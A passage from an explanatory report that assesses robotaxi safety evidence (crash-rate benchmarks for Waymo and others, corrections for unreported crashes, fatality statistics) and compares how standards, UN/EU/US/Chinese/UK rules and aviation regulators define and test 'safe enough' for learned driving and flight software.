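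Some outside analyses are less favourable. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses state, federal and company data to compare driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers' and Cruise's was significantly higher, but Chen and Shladover called the analysis tentative because the driverless mileage was so small. Jang also cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted cars with 35,113 human ones. The automated and assisted cars did better in most conditions, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk and about twice as frequent in turns. These results are hard to apply to robotaxis because the study includes cars with a human driver.

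In slides on California's 2022–2023 crash data, Cummings listed rear-end crashes and unexpected actions by other road users alongside perception and planning problems. The slides include no rates, so they show more about how the cars crash than how often.

### Which crashes to count

Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes and a third of those with injuries, partly because they fear higher insurance premiums, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Robotaxi companies have to report far more. Researchers can correct for this difference by adding the unreported human crashes or removing the minor robotaxi ones.

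Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and it raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent.

Teoh and colleagues instead read each crash description and removed the crash if they judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police had the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. The result depends heavily on these judgements, since counting all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the sample would give Waymo a crash rate 83 percent higher than the human rate.

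The cars would be only as safe as human drivers by this measure if the team had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes it judged too minor, which seems unlikely. Police involvement is a rough way to check. The federal data include a record of police involvement for 16 percent of the crashes the team excluded across all companies. Restoring 16 percent of Waymo's excluded crashes would add 49 crashes and still leave its rate 44 percent below the human rate.

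### Which human drivers to compare with

Where the human drivers in a benchmark drive can matter more than the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure to only about 1.87. In Phoenix, the same correction makes the two benchmarks nearly equal, at 1.96 and 1.95.

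Geography is probably the main reason for the gap. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be in dense districts with more crashes. Measured against the adjusted IIHS figure, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64 percent instead of 90. Waymo's benchmark matches its driving better but depends on a model of how risk varies between streets. The IIHS benchmark is simpler but probably makes human drivers look too safe.

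Both benchmarks also include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes them right for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but too easy a test for anyone who expects a machine to match a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average does not make a fleet "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate directly. The insurance study came closest by comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars, and the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

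### Crashes from behind

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91 percent lower than that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind in 13 crashes. That rate was 40 percent lower than for human drivers, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Without using mileage, Jang compared how often driverless cars strike another vehicle in rear-end crashes with how often they are struck. Each rear-end crash between human drivers has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the two roles are equally common. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, the driverless car was the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck.

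Companies can cite this ratio as evidence that other people cause the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. But phantom braking can cause a crash in which the braking car is the one hit.

If this happened often, other vehicles should hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human drivers. The rates appear close in Waymo's own data. The company reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 for the human benchmark. The benchmark driver was presumably the one struck in about half of the 169, or roughly 85. If Jang's ratio also holds for Waymo's 88, its cars were struck in about 78. The improvement in rear-end crashes therefore seems to come almost entirely from hitting other vehicles less often. Odd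 braking could still have caused some of the 78, and the company's description of a crash would not necessarily show it.

### Empty cars, remote staff and avoided roads

A robotaxi on its way to a customer has no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Jang calculated that 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars involved an injury, compared with 28 percent of driverless-car crashes and 44 percent of those in which the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about two-fifths of the gap in injury rates between human-driven and driverless cars. They can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

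The crash rate also describes the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars. That is appropriate for a passenger or a city, but the rate might rise if a company gave each remote worker twice as many cars. Federal crash reports don't help much in judging the staff's role, because they don't distinguish between advising a car and steering it. Waymo lists the operator of its driverless cars as "none", while Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that counting only crashes marked "none" would give 455 from Waymo and one from any other company.

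Waymo can also withdraw its cars from roads or weather they handle badly, as it did after the floods and the freeway incidents, while human drivers usually still have to make the trip. Suppose severe weather accounts for 2 percent of human miles and 6 percent of human crashes. A fleet that drove exactly as well as humans but stayed parked in such weather would have a crash rate 4 percent lower than theirs. Avoidance on that scale could not produce a 68 percent difference. Waymo's cars also don't drive only in easy conditions, since 41 percent of their crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers.

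Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can say how much of this difference comes from Waymo driving more on slower streets.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, explains that there is no comparable rate for Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis because the companies don't publish their mileage, and federal rules don't require them to. The public record up to 2024 contains 53 crashes of Zoox cars, ten of them possibly serious enough for a police report, but whether ten is a good or a terrible result depends on the distance driven. Crash figures for Tesla's driver assistance can't be used instead, because they reflect the combined performance of the software and a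 supervising human.

Jang's method does not require mileage data, so it covers every company that reports. With the largest operator left out, driverless cars still rear-ended other vehicles only about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. However, the confidence interval runs from 0 to 45, and the ratio does not measure how often the cars crash.

The federal order applies only to US roads, so none of these comparisons covers the robotaxis that Baidu and other Chinese companies run in China. A similar study there would need crash reports, mileage and a human benchmark, which would have to be local because traffic and reporting habits differ from those in the US.

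### Why takeovers were a poor measure

Before driverless services existed, journalists often ranked companies by "disengagements", the times a test driver took over or the software handed back control. California required companies to report disengagements each year, and a company with few per mile looked advanced.

In an invented example, company A tells its drivers to intervene whenever they feel uneasy. They take over ten times in 10,000 miles, and one of those situations would have ended in a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait. Over the same distance they take over only twice, but both situations would have ended in a crash. B therefore has a fifth as many takeovers as A, even though its cars got into twice as many situations that would have ended in a crash. B could lower its takeover rate further by testing on empty suburban roads. Public rankings also gave companies a reason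 to discourage drivers from intervening, which a test programme should never do.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. For each event in which the driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise, then analysed the simulated collisions together with the real ones. Within the usual limits of simulation, this is much more informative than a count of takeovers, because it estimates what the vehicle would have done without the driver.

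Crash rates from cars with test drivers are also difficult to interpret. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives rates of 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise in California between 2015 and 2019, compared with about 4.4 for US passenger cars. The California rates are inflated by reports of trivial damage, but they also leave out crashes that the test drivers prevented, and no one can calculate the net effect.

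### Whether the mileage is enough to compare deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. As a rough check, the IIHS figures show that human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The usual national figure, quoted in APM Research Lab's *Ten Across*, is lower, at about 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a single death can involve several vehicles.

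The IIHS study recorded no fatal crashes for Waymo in 50 million miles. But a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have had about 1.1 on average over that distance, and none a third of the time.

Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to six. Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, without giving the deaths separately. If none of the three was fatal, the evidence would be strong, because a fleet with the human rate would have no fatal crashes only about one time in 400. The evidence would be weak if all three were fatal, since such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. The conclusion therefore depends on two or three events. The human figure also includes fast main roads, where crashes are more often deadly and where Waymo may drive less, so six is probably too high.

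A raw count of deaths would also include some that hardly any driver could have prevented. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The death totals are so small that one such crash can change the result.

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, its total would have reached roughly 350 million by the end of November, which is still too few to establish whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. The 95 percent reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between robotaxis and human drivers.

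### A good average with unusual failures

After the IIHS study, the institute's president, David Harkey, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers" (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The incident record is consistent with this, because a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that people seldom make. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), a human driver would probably have stopped with a pedestrian under the car, whereas the Cruise robotaxi pulled over. Crash tables don't show this difference, because they count the event as one injury crash like any other.

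Crash records omit many failures that involve no collision. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anyone, even if the patient then arrives too late. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, described a robotaxi blocking an ambulance in Austin and explained that federal crash data seldom include such cases. Streetsblog USA made the same point about robotaxis that pass school buses or block bike lanes.

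The averages are also a poor guide to a new city until the cars have driven there for some time. In Austin, Waymo's cars looked slightly worse than human drivers after half a million miles, but after 21 million miles Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Its injury rate is fairly steady across the five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, which gives some confidence about similar cities. None of the five gets much snow, so the record is less useful for predicting winter safety in a city like Minneapolis.

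New software is harder to judge, because Waymo combines the miles from all its versions. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for four weeks while the fleet was driving 4 million miles a week, the cars would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. Across all 271.3 million miles, the rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and the advertised reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent. Anyone who analyzed those four weeks separately would probably notice the change, but only after about ten extra injury crashes.

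## What standards and laws require of road vehicles, and where they differ

Crash records reveal a dangerous update only after it has hurt people, so engineers and governments have also set out what a company must show before its cars carry passengers. Engineers have written standards, which are usually voluntary, and governments have written laws. If engineers and regulators agreed on a method, their standards and laws would contain the same tests and pass marks.

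### Six standards and few pass marks

| Standard | What it covers | Evidence required | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Harm from faults in electronics and software | Hazard analysis, design records, tests, hardware failure rates | For hardware failures, but not for driving |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm from a weakness in the design when nothing has broken, or from foreseeable misuse | Known triggering conditions, tests of each, and a search for unknown ones | Set by the developer |
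| UL 4600 (third edition 2023) | The whole autonomous product, including its upkeep | A safety case and an independent assessment | None |
| ISO 34502 (2022) | Scenario tests for motorways | Scenarios covering perception, traffic and vehicle control | Avoid foreseeable collisions that a careful, competent driver could prevent |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Level 3 and 4 systems, from design to use on the road | Design measures, test results and monitoring after release | None |
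| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Requirements for data and training, tests, and an argument that the component is safe | None |

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazard from A to D by how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. For a hazard rated D, the target for random hardware failures that could cause it is less than one per 100 million hours. This target is measurable, but it only covers faults such as a burnt-out capacitor. It doesn't count failures where a working camera sends a clear picture to a network that has never learned to recognise an overturned motorcycle. The rating also assumes a driver who might avoid the harm. A robotaxi has no driver, so analysts generally have to assume that the harm can't be avoided.

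ISO 21448, whose grid of known and unknown situations appeared earlier, covers the motorcycle case. Developers set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance at which they will judge the system safe enough, and then work out how much testing would show that the car meets it. The standard does not fix the criterion, so two companies can both follow it and aim for different levels of safety.

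Philip Koopman, who warned about the heavy tail of rare faults, led the writing of UL 4600. The standard lists many topics, and a company must cover each one in its safety case or explain why it doesn't apply. It does not set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

ISO 34502 comes closest to setting a pass mark for driving, but testers still have to decide how quickly a hypothetical careful driver would react. It also covers only motorways, so it doesn't address crosswalks.

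According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 does not apply to systems that were already in use or under development when it was published. This probably exempts most of today's robotaxis.

These standards mostly complement each other. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, ISO 26262 covers a failed camera, ISO 21448 covers interference from low sun, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers problems with the images used to train the network. ISO 34502 explains how to build and vary test scenarios, while UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover how to combine the safety evidence. A company that follows all six must still decide for itself how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

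### One claim from a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. An assessor then looks for gaps.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will very rarely pass a stopped school bus illegally. It might divide the claim like this, with invented evidence:

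| Smaller claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus in time | 4,000 recorded encounters, with none missed | All the recordings come from three cities |
| The car waits until the bus turns off its lights | 20,000 simulated encounters, all passed | The results apply to one software version |
| Remote staff do not send the car past the bus | 500 audited answers, all correct | Staff knew about the audit |
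| The company would notice a violation within a day | 30 staged violations, all detected | Software that misses a bus may also miss the violation |

Two of these weak points, software updates and remote staff, have already led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

The evidence also shows less than it seems to. By the rule of three from the mileage calculations, 4,000 encounters without a miss show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about one in 1,300. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses each school day, it could still miss one or two a day. Similarly, the remote staff's 500 correct answers show only that their error rate is below about one in 170. If the cars ask for help at one bus in 20, the staff could still give a wrong answer every other day.

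An assessor can calculate all of this from the safety case, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a company's unsupported assurance. But to accept or reject the claim, the assessor needs to know how many violations count as "very rarely".

### The UN rules adopted in June

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. It voted twice because countries belong to two agreements. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* reported that countries in a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for the rules, and that 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add them to a 1998 agreement.

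The two versions of the UN rules on automated driving systems have different legal effects. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the version under the 1958 agreement binds the countries that apply it, and each recognises the others' approvals. The version under the 1998 agreement is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

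As of December 2026, the binding version is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the rules will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules have five main parts:

- A safety management system, which is the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks. An auditor at Uber in 2018 might have noticed that managers rarely reviewed video of the safety operators.
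- Credible testing on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The company has to show where its simulator can and cannot be trusted.
- A safety case.
- Monitoring after release, with reports to the authorities about significant safety events.
- Recording of data, so that investigators can find out what the system was doing.

The driving requirements are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no numerical performance thresholds, and their absence was deliberate. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring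 than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

Governments also proposed changes within months of the vote. At an October meeting, according to summaries from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK listed requirements that lacked assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that matched no requirement. The European Commission proposed a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and objective, measurable criteria for which events companies must report. The UK also suggested considering rules for how a car should behave when it expects remote help and gets none. Waymo's cars faced this situation during the San Francisco power cut, six months before the vote.

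Japan was concerned that, with end-to-end systems, investigators might be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. It proposed identifying the issues first and then considering amendments to the rules.

Some of the detail will come from guidance. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority would verify that a company's safety policy includes "evidence of commitment to safety" and ways of involving staff in a safety culture. Uber's case showed that these things matter, but a company can describe them well without practising them. A guidance document on the evidence companies need to provide went to the forum's session of 16–20 November.

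### The EU's formulas

The EU already had a more detailed law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, drive between fixed points, or park themselves. The Commission has since amended it, most recently in a version dated 24 March 2026. The figures below come from the original text.

The regulation combines a safety case with numerical tests. In one of these, another vehicle cuts in ahead, and the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than:

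*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the car's braking rate, *ρ* is its reaction time, and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation uses 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres per second, this gives:

11.1 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.18 seconds

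That is a gap of 13 metres. A driver who braked equally hard but took a second to react would need 23 metres:

| Closing speed | Gap above which the car must avoid a collision | Gap needed with a one-second reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4 metres | 9 metres |
| 40 km/h | 13 metres | 23 metres |
| 60 km/h | 27 metres | 42 metres |

In this scenario, the EU requires more than the reactions of a careful human driver. A system that only matched such a driver would hit the other car at gaps where the regulation requires it to stop in time.

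The University of Michigan's cut-in test sets a different limit from the EU's. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, the EU formula requires the car to avoid a collision at gaps above 2.3 metres. The Michigan team considers it difficult but possible to avoid a collision at a gap of 1.5 metres, and it fails a car that collides even once. A collision at that gap would therefore fail the Michigan test without breaking the EU's cut-in rule. The EU measures the gap slightly later, when the cars would normally be even closer, so the timing doesn't explain the difference.

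Other limits leave similar gaps. At speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, a car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 kilometres an hour. The requirement is less strict if the pedestrian runs. If a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 kilometres an hour.

The regulation also applies the cut-in thresholds "independently of environmental conditions", although packed snow typically allows much weaker braking than 6 metres per second squared. A manufacturer could exclude snow from the operating domain. The manufacturer can also depart from the listed parameters if it documents its reasons, shows that the car is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports its assumptions with monitoring data.

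For everything else, the manufacturer must create scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures of remote help if the car depends on it. The regulation names roadworks, police officers and emergency vehicles among the things a car must respond to appropriately, but engineers still have to work out which responses are appropriate.

The rule for what to do after a crash illustrates the difficulty. The system must aim to bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Elsewhere, the regulation describes this manoeuvre as coming to a standstill in the safest possible place. Because the Cruise robotaxi's software did not detect that a woman was under the car, an engineer could read the rule as permitting the manoeuvre that dragged her.

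A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure. Demonstrating this target on the road with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. An authority applying the target before release would therefore have to accept indirect evidence.

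### China, Britain and the United States

China published its own mandatory standard in August 2026. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) had reported in June that the standard would build on the UN rules with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and strengthen user training to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that it also adds standardised test scenarios. Because China helped write the UN text, adding scenarios suggests that it considered the general requirements insufficient for its own approvals.

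Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for safer roads overall and for automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so as of December 2026 companies have a safety target but no complete way to show they have met it.

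In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, a system called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order recalls afterwards. Those standards cover things such as brakes and lights, but none tests how well an automated driving system drives, so a company can certify a robotaxi with ordinary controls without it passing a driving test. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads.

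In July 2026 NHTSA announced work on the first national performance standard for such systems. According to Sidley, federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. NHTSA will therefore probably need to write the kind of measurable tests that the UN rules omit. Sidley thought the US would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases, roadworks, emergency workers and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

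| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules under the 1958 agreement | Expected in force in January 2027 | An approval authority |
| UN rules under the 1998 agreement | Adopted, but not binding until a country puts them into law | Each country decides |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments | An approval authority or a technical service acting for it |
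| China's mandatory standard | Published in August 2026 | Government approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, with the full system planned for 2027 | The government |
| US federal law | No performance standard for automated driving | The manufacturer |

### One fleet and three acceptance criteria

These laws define "safe enough" in three main ways, and the same fleet can meet one criterion while failing another. A system may have to be free of unreasonable risk, safer than the average driver, or at least as safe as a careful and competent driver.

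Here are the injury crashes of an invented robotaxi fleet over 100 million miles, with the number that human drivers would have in the same places:

| Situation | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| All other driving | 300 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 320 | 150 | 180 |

The fleet easily passes a criterion based on average drivers, because it has 44 percent fewer injury crashes than they do, but it fails one based on careful drivers, because it has 20 percent more than they do. In roadworks, it does worse than both groups.

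Whether the fleet is free of unreasonable risk depends on the definition. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An assessor would pass the fleet on its total risk, but would fail it if they treated roadworks as a separate situation. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it morally unacceptable in the circumstances. By that definition, the company might fail for sending cars into roadworks after learning that they were dangerous there, however safe the fleet was on average.

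The company could remove the worst problem by keeping its cars away from roadworks. The fleet would then have 150 injury crashes, half as many as average drivers would have in the remaining situations. That is still 7 percent more than careful drivers would have, so the fleet would not meet the strictest criterion.

The UN rules require automated driving systems to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. But nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers, so companies have to estimate one or compare the system's behaviour with that of a careful driver. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the careful-driver standard and does not favour any one approach.

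One approach is to compare the car with a mathematical model of a driver in the same scenario. Some models in current use assume that the driver either does nothing or brakes fully once danger appears. They leave out much of what makes a driver careful, such as slowing down beside a row of parked vans before anyone steps out. A car could match one of these models in every emergency and still get into more emergencies than a careful driver would.

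Another approach is to check for specific behaviours, such as slowing down beside those vans. This gives credit for anticipation, but two companies could choose different behaviours to check and both claim to match the same careful driver.

### What regulators agree on and who checks it

As of December 2026, regulators largely agree on the kinds of evidence a company should submit. The UN text calls for safety management, several kinds of testing, a safety case and monitoring after release. The EU's requirements are similar, China's standard builds on the UN text, and NHTSA has proposed guidance on much the same subjects. This is progress because a company can use much of the same evidence in several countries.

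There is much less agreement on which scenarios to run, how well the car must do in them, and who checks the results. The last question matters more because of mutual recognition under the 1958 agreement, which lets a car approved in one country be sold in the others without further checks. Those countries therefore rely heavily on the judgement of the approving authority's engineers, whom they did not choose. At a drafting meeting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to countries that receive approved cars. The UK's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval.

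Critics say this arrangement lets companies grade themselves. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines the operating domain and the acceptance criteria, generates many of the scenarios, and declares that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An authority reviews this work and carries out what the regulation calls "targeted spot checks and tests". The authority sees mostly what the company has chosen to collect, and usually knows far less about the system than the company does.

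A larger spot check is more likely to find errors. Suppose a company reports 10,000 simulated passes, but 1 percent of them are wrong because of an error in its simulator. An authority that reruns 50 at random in a reliable simulator has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one wrong result. Rerunning 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. If the authority uses the company's own simulator, it may find none, because the same error will affect the reruns.

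Defenders of the approach reply that a fixed test would be worse. Manufacturers could tune their cars to it, as they may have done with published tests of emergency braking. It could also go out of date quickly, since a test designed for modular systems might poorly suit a single end-to-end network. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomed rules that do not depend on a particular technology and could keep countries from making conflicting demands. Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that they were "not a compromise on safety".

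Regulators can require both a safety case and fixed tests, as the EU does. A few numerical tests can keep out cars with obvious weaknesses, while the safety case covers situations that no short list could. China seems to have added scenarios for the same reason. Fixed tests would still need regular updates, and passing them should not count as proof that a car is safe everywhere.

A proposal from the Netherlands at an October meeting would rely even more on companies' procedures. GlobalAutoRegs' summary describes an "AI Management System" that would regulate how a company handles data, trains models and controls changes. This would remove the need for product-specific AI tests and for new approval when a model changes. But the 50 copies of one network that performed so differently on pixelated pictures all came from the same training procedure, so an audit of that procedure alone could not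 have distinguished the good copies from the bad.

Authorities could partly answer both sides' objections by choosing some scenarios themselves after the company has submitted its case. The company could not prepare for those exact scenarios, and the authority could change them as the technology changed. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules already allow authorities to require demonstrations and extra tests. How often authorities require them will depend partly on whether they have the staff, test tracks and simulators to run them.

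*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation of this technology". The governments that wrote the rules evidently agree, since they have already planned the next round of work through 2028. Companies can apply for approval under the first version as soon as it takes effect, and the authorities that receive the applications will have to choose thresholds that the text leaves open.

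## How aviation, medicine and defence test systems that learn

Aviation authorities, medical regulators and armed forces were approving dangerous machines long before robotaxis existed. None has yet found a way to test learned software to its usual standard, so road regulators have no such method to copy from them. Most instead limit what the software may do or put a trained person in charge of it.

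The sectors start from the same approach. As the National Academies describe it, engineers list the harms a system could cause, estimate how severe and likely each one is, and reduce the risk below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on how the system is used, so the same aircraft can have a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military service.

### Why aviation's software rules do not fit

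DO-178C, aviation's software guidance, depends on written requirements and a useful measure of structural coverage, and a neural network has neither. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes a further problem that arises after training. Developers train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, and the conversion can change its outputs. If rounding the parameters moves a score from 0.51 to 0.49, for example, an obstacle warning with a threshold of 0.5 will not sound.

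The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance."

How much this matters depends on what the software does. Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, and for large aircraft it also limits how often each kind of failure may occur. The last column uses the rule of three from the mileage calculations.

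| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | One in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | One in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | One in 100,000 | 300,000 |
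| D | Minor | None | None |

A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about ten months to complete the test hours needed for level C, 82 years for level B and 8,200 years for level A. Authorities have never required such a test for conventional software. Instead, they accept evidence that developers followed the DO-178C process, and they do not assign the software a failure rate. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a learned component.

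In response, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially accept no learned components at levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It will also accept only networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples, so a network cannot keep learning in flight.

### Two regulators and a late standard

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many products. The central idea of the guidance is "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished network, meant to find errors in learning as other checks find errors in code. Developers must also quantify how much worse the network might perform on new inputs than it did in tests.

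One common bound shows what such a number looks like. If a tester runs *n* independent cases, then with 95 percent confidence the true error rate is no more than this much above the measured one:

√(3 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 test pictures, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that got 1 percent of them wrong could have a true error rate as high as 2.2 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. The margin holds only if the pictures come from the same conditions as the flights.

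The FAA began with individual products instead. Its best-known case is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The tool uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed too much computing power. Collins submitted its training data, test results and a description of the conditions the tool would operate in, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet its rules. The tool is at level D because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

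The network was also unusually easy to test because an algorithm already existed for the same task. Engineers could in principle calculate the right altitude for any combination of weight, wind and temperature, and compare it with the network's answer. They can't check a network that recognises pedestrians this way, because no algorithm gives the right answer for every image.

A joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is supposed to combine the two approaches. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025, but this had moved to June 2026 in slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents on example uses and on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

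The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also worries about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network. It would rather see evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. For the altitude tool, a tester might check that adding 100 kilograms of fuel doesn't change the recommended altitude by 4,000 feet.

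EASA's legal rules are unfinished too. In November 2025 the agency proposed general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as its expected date.

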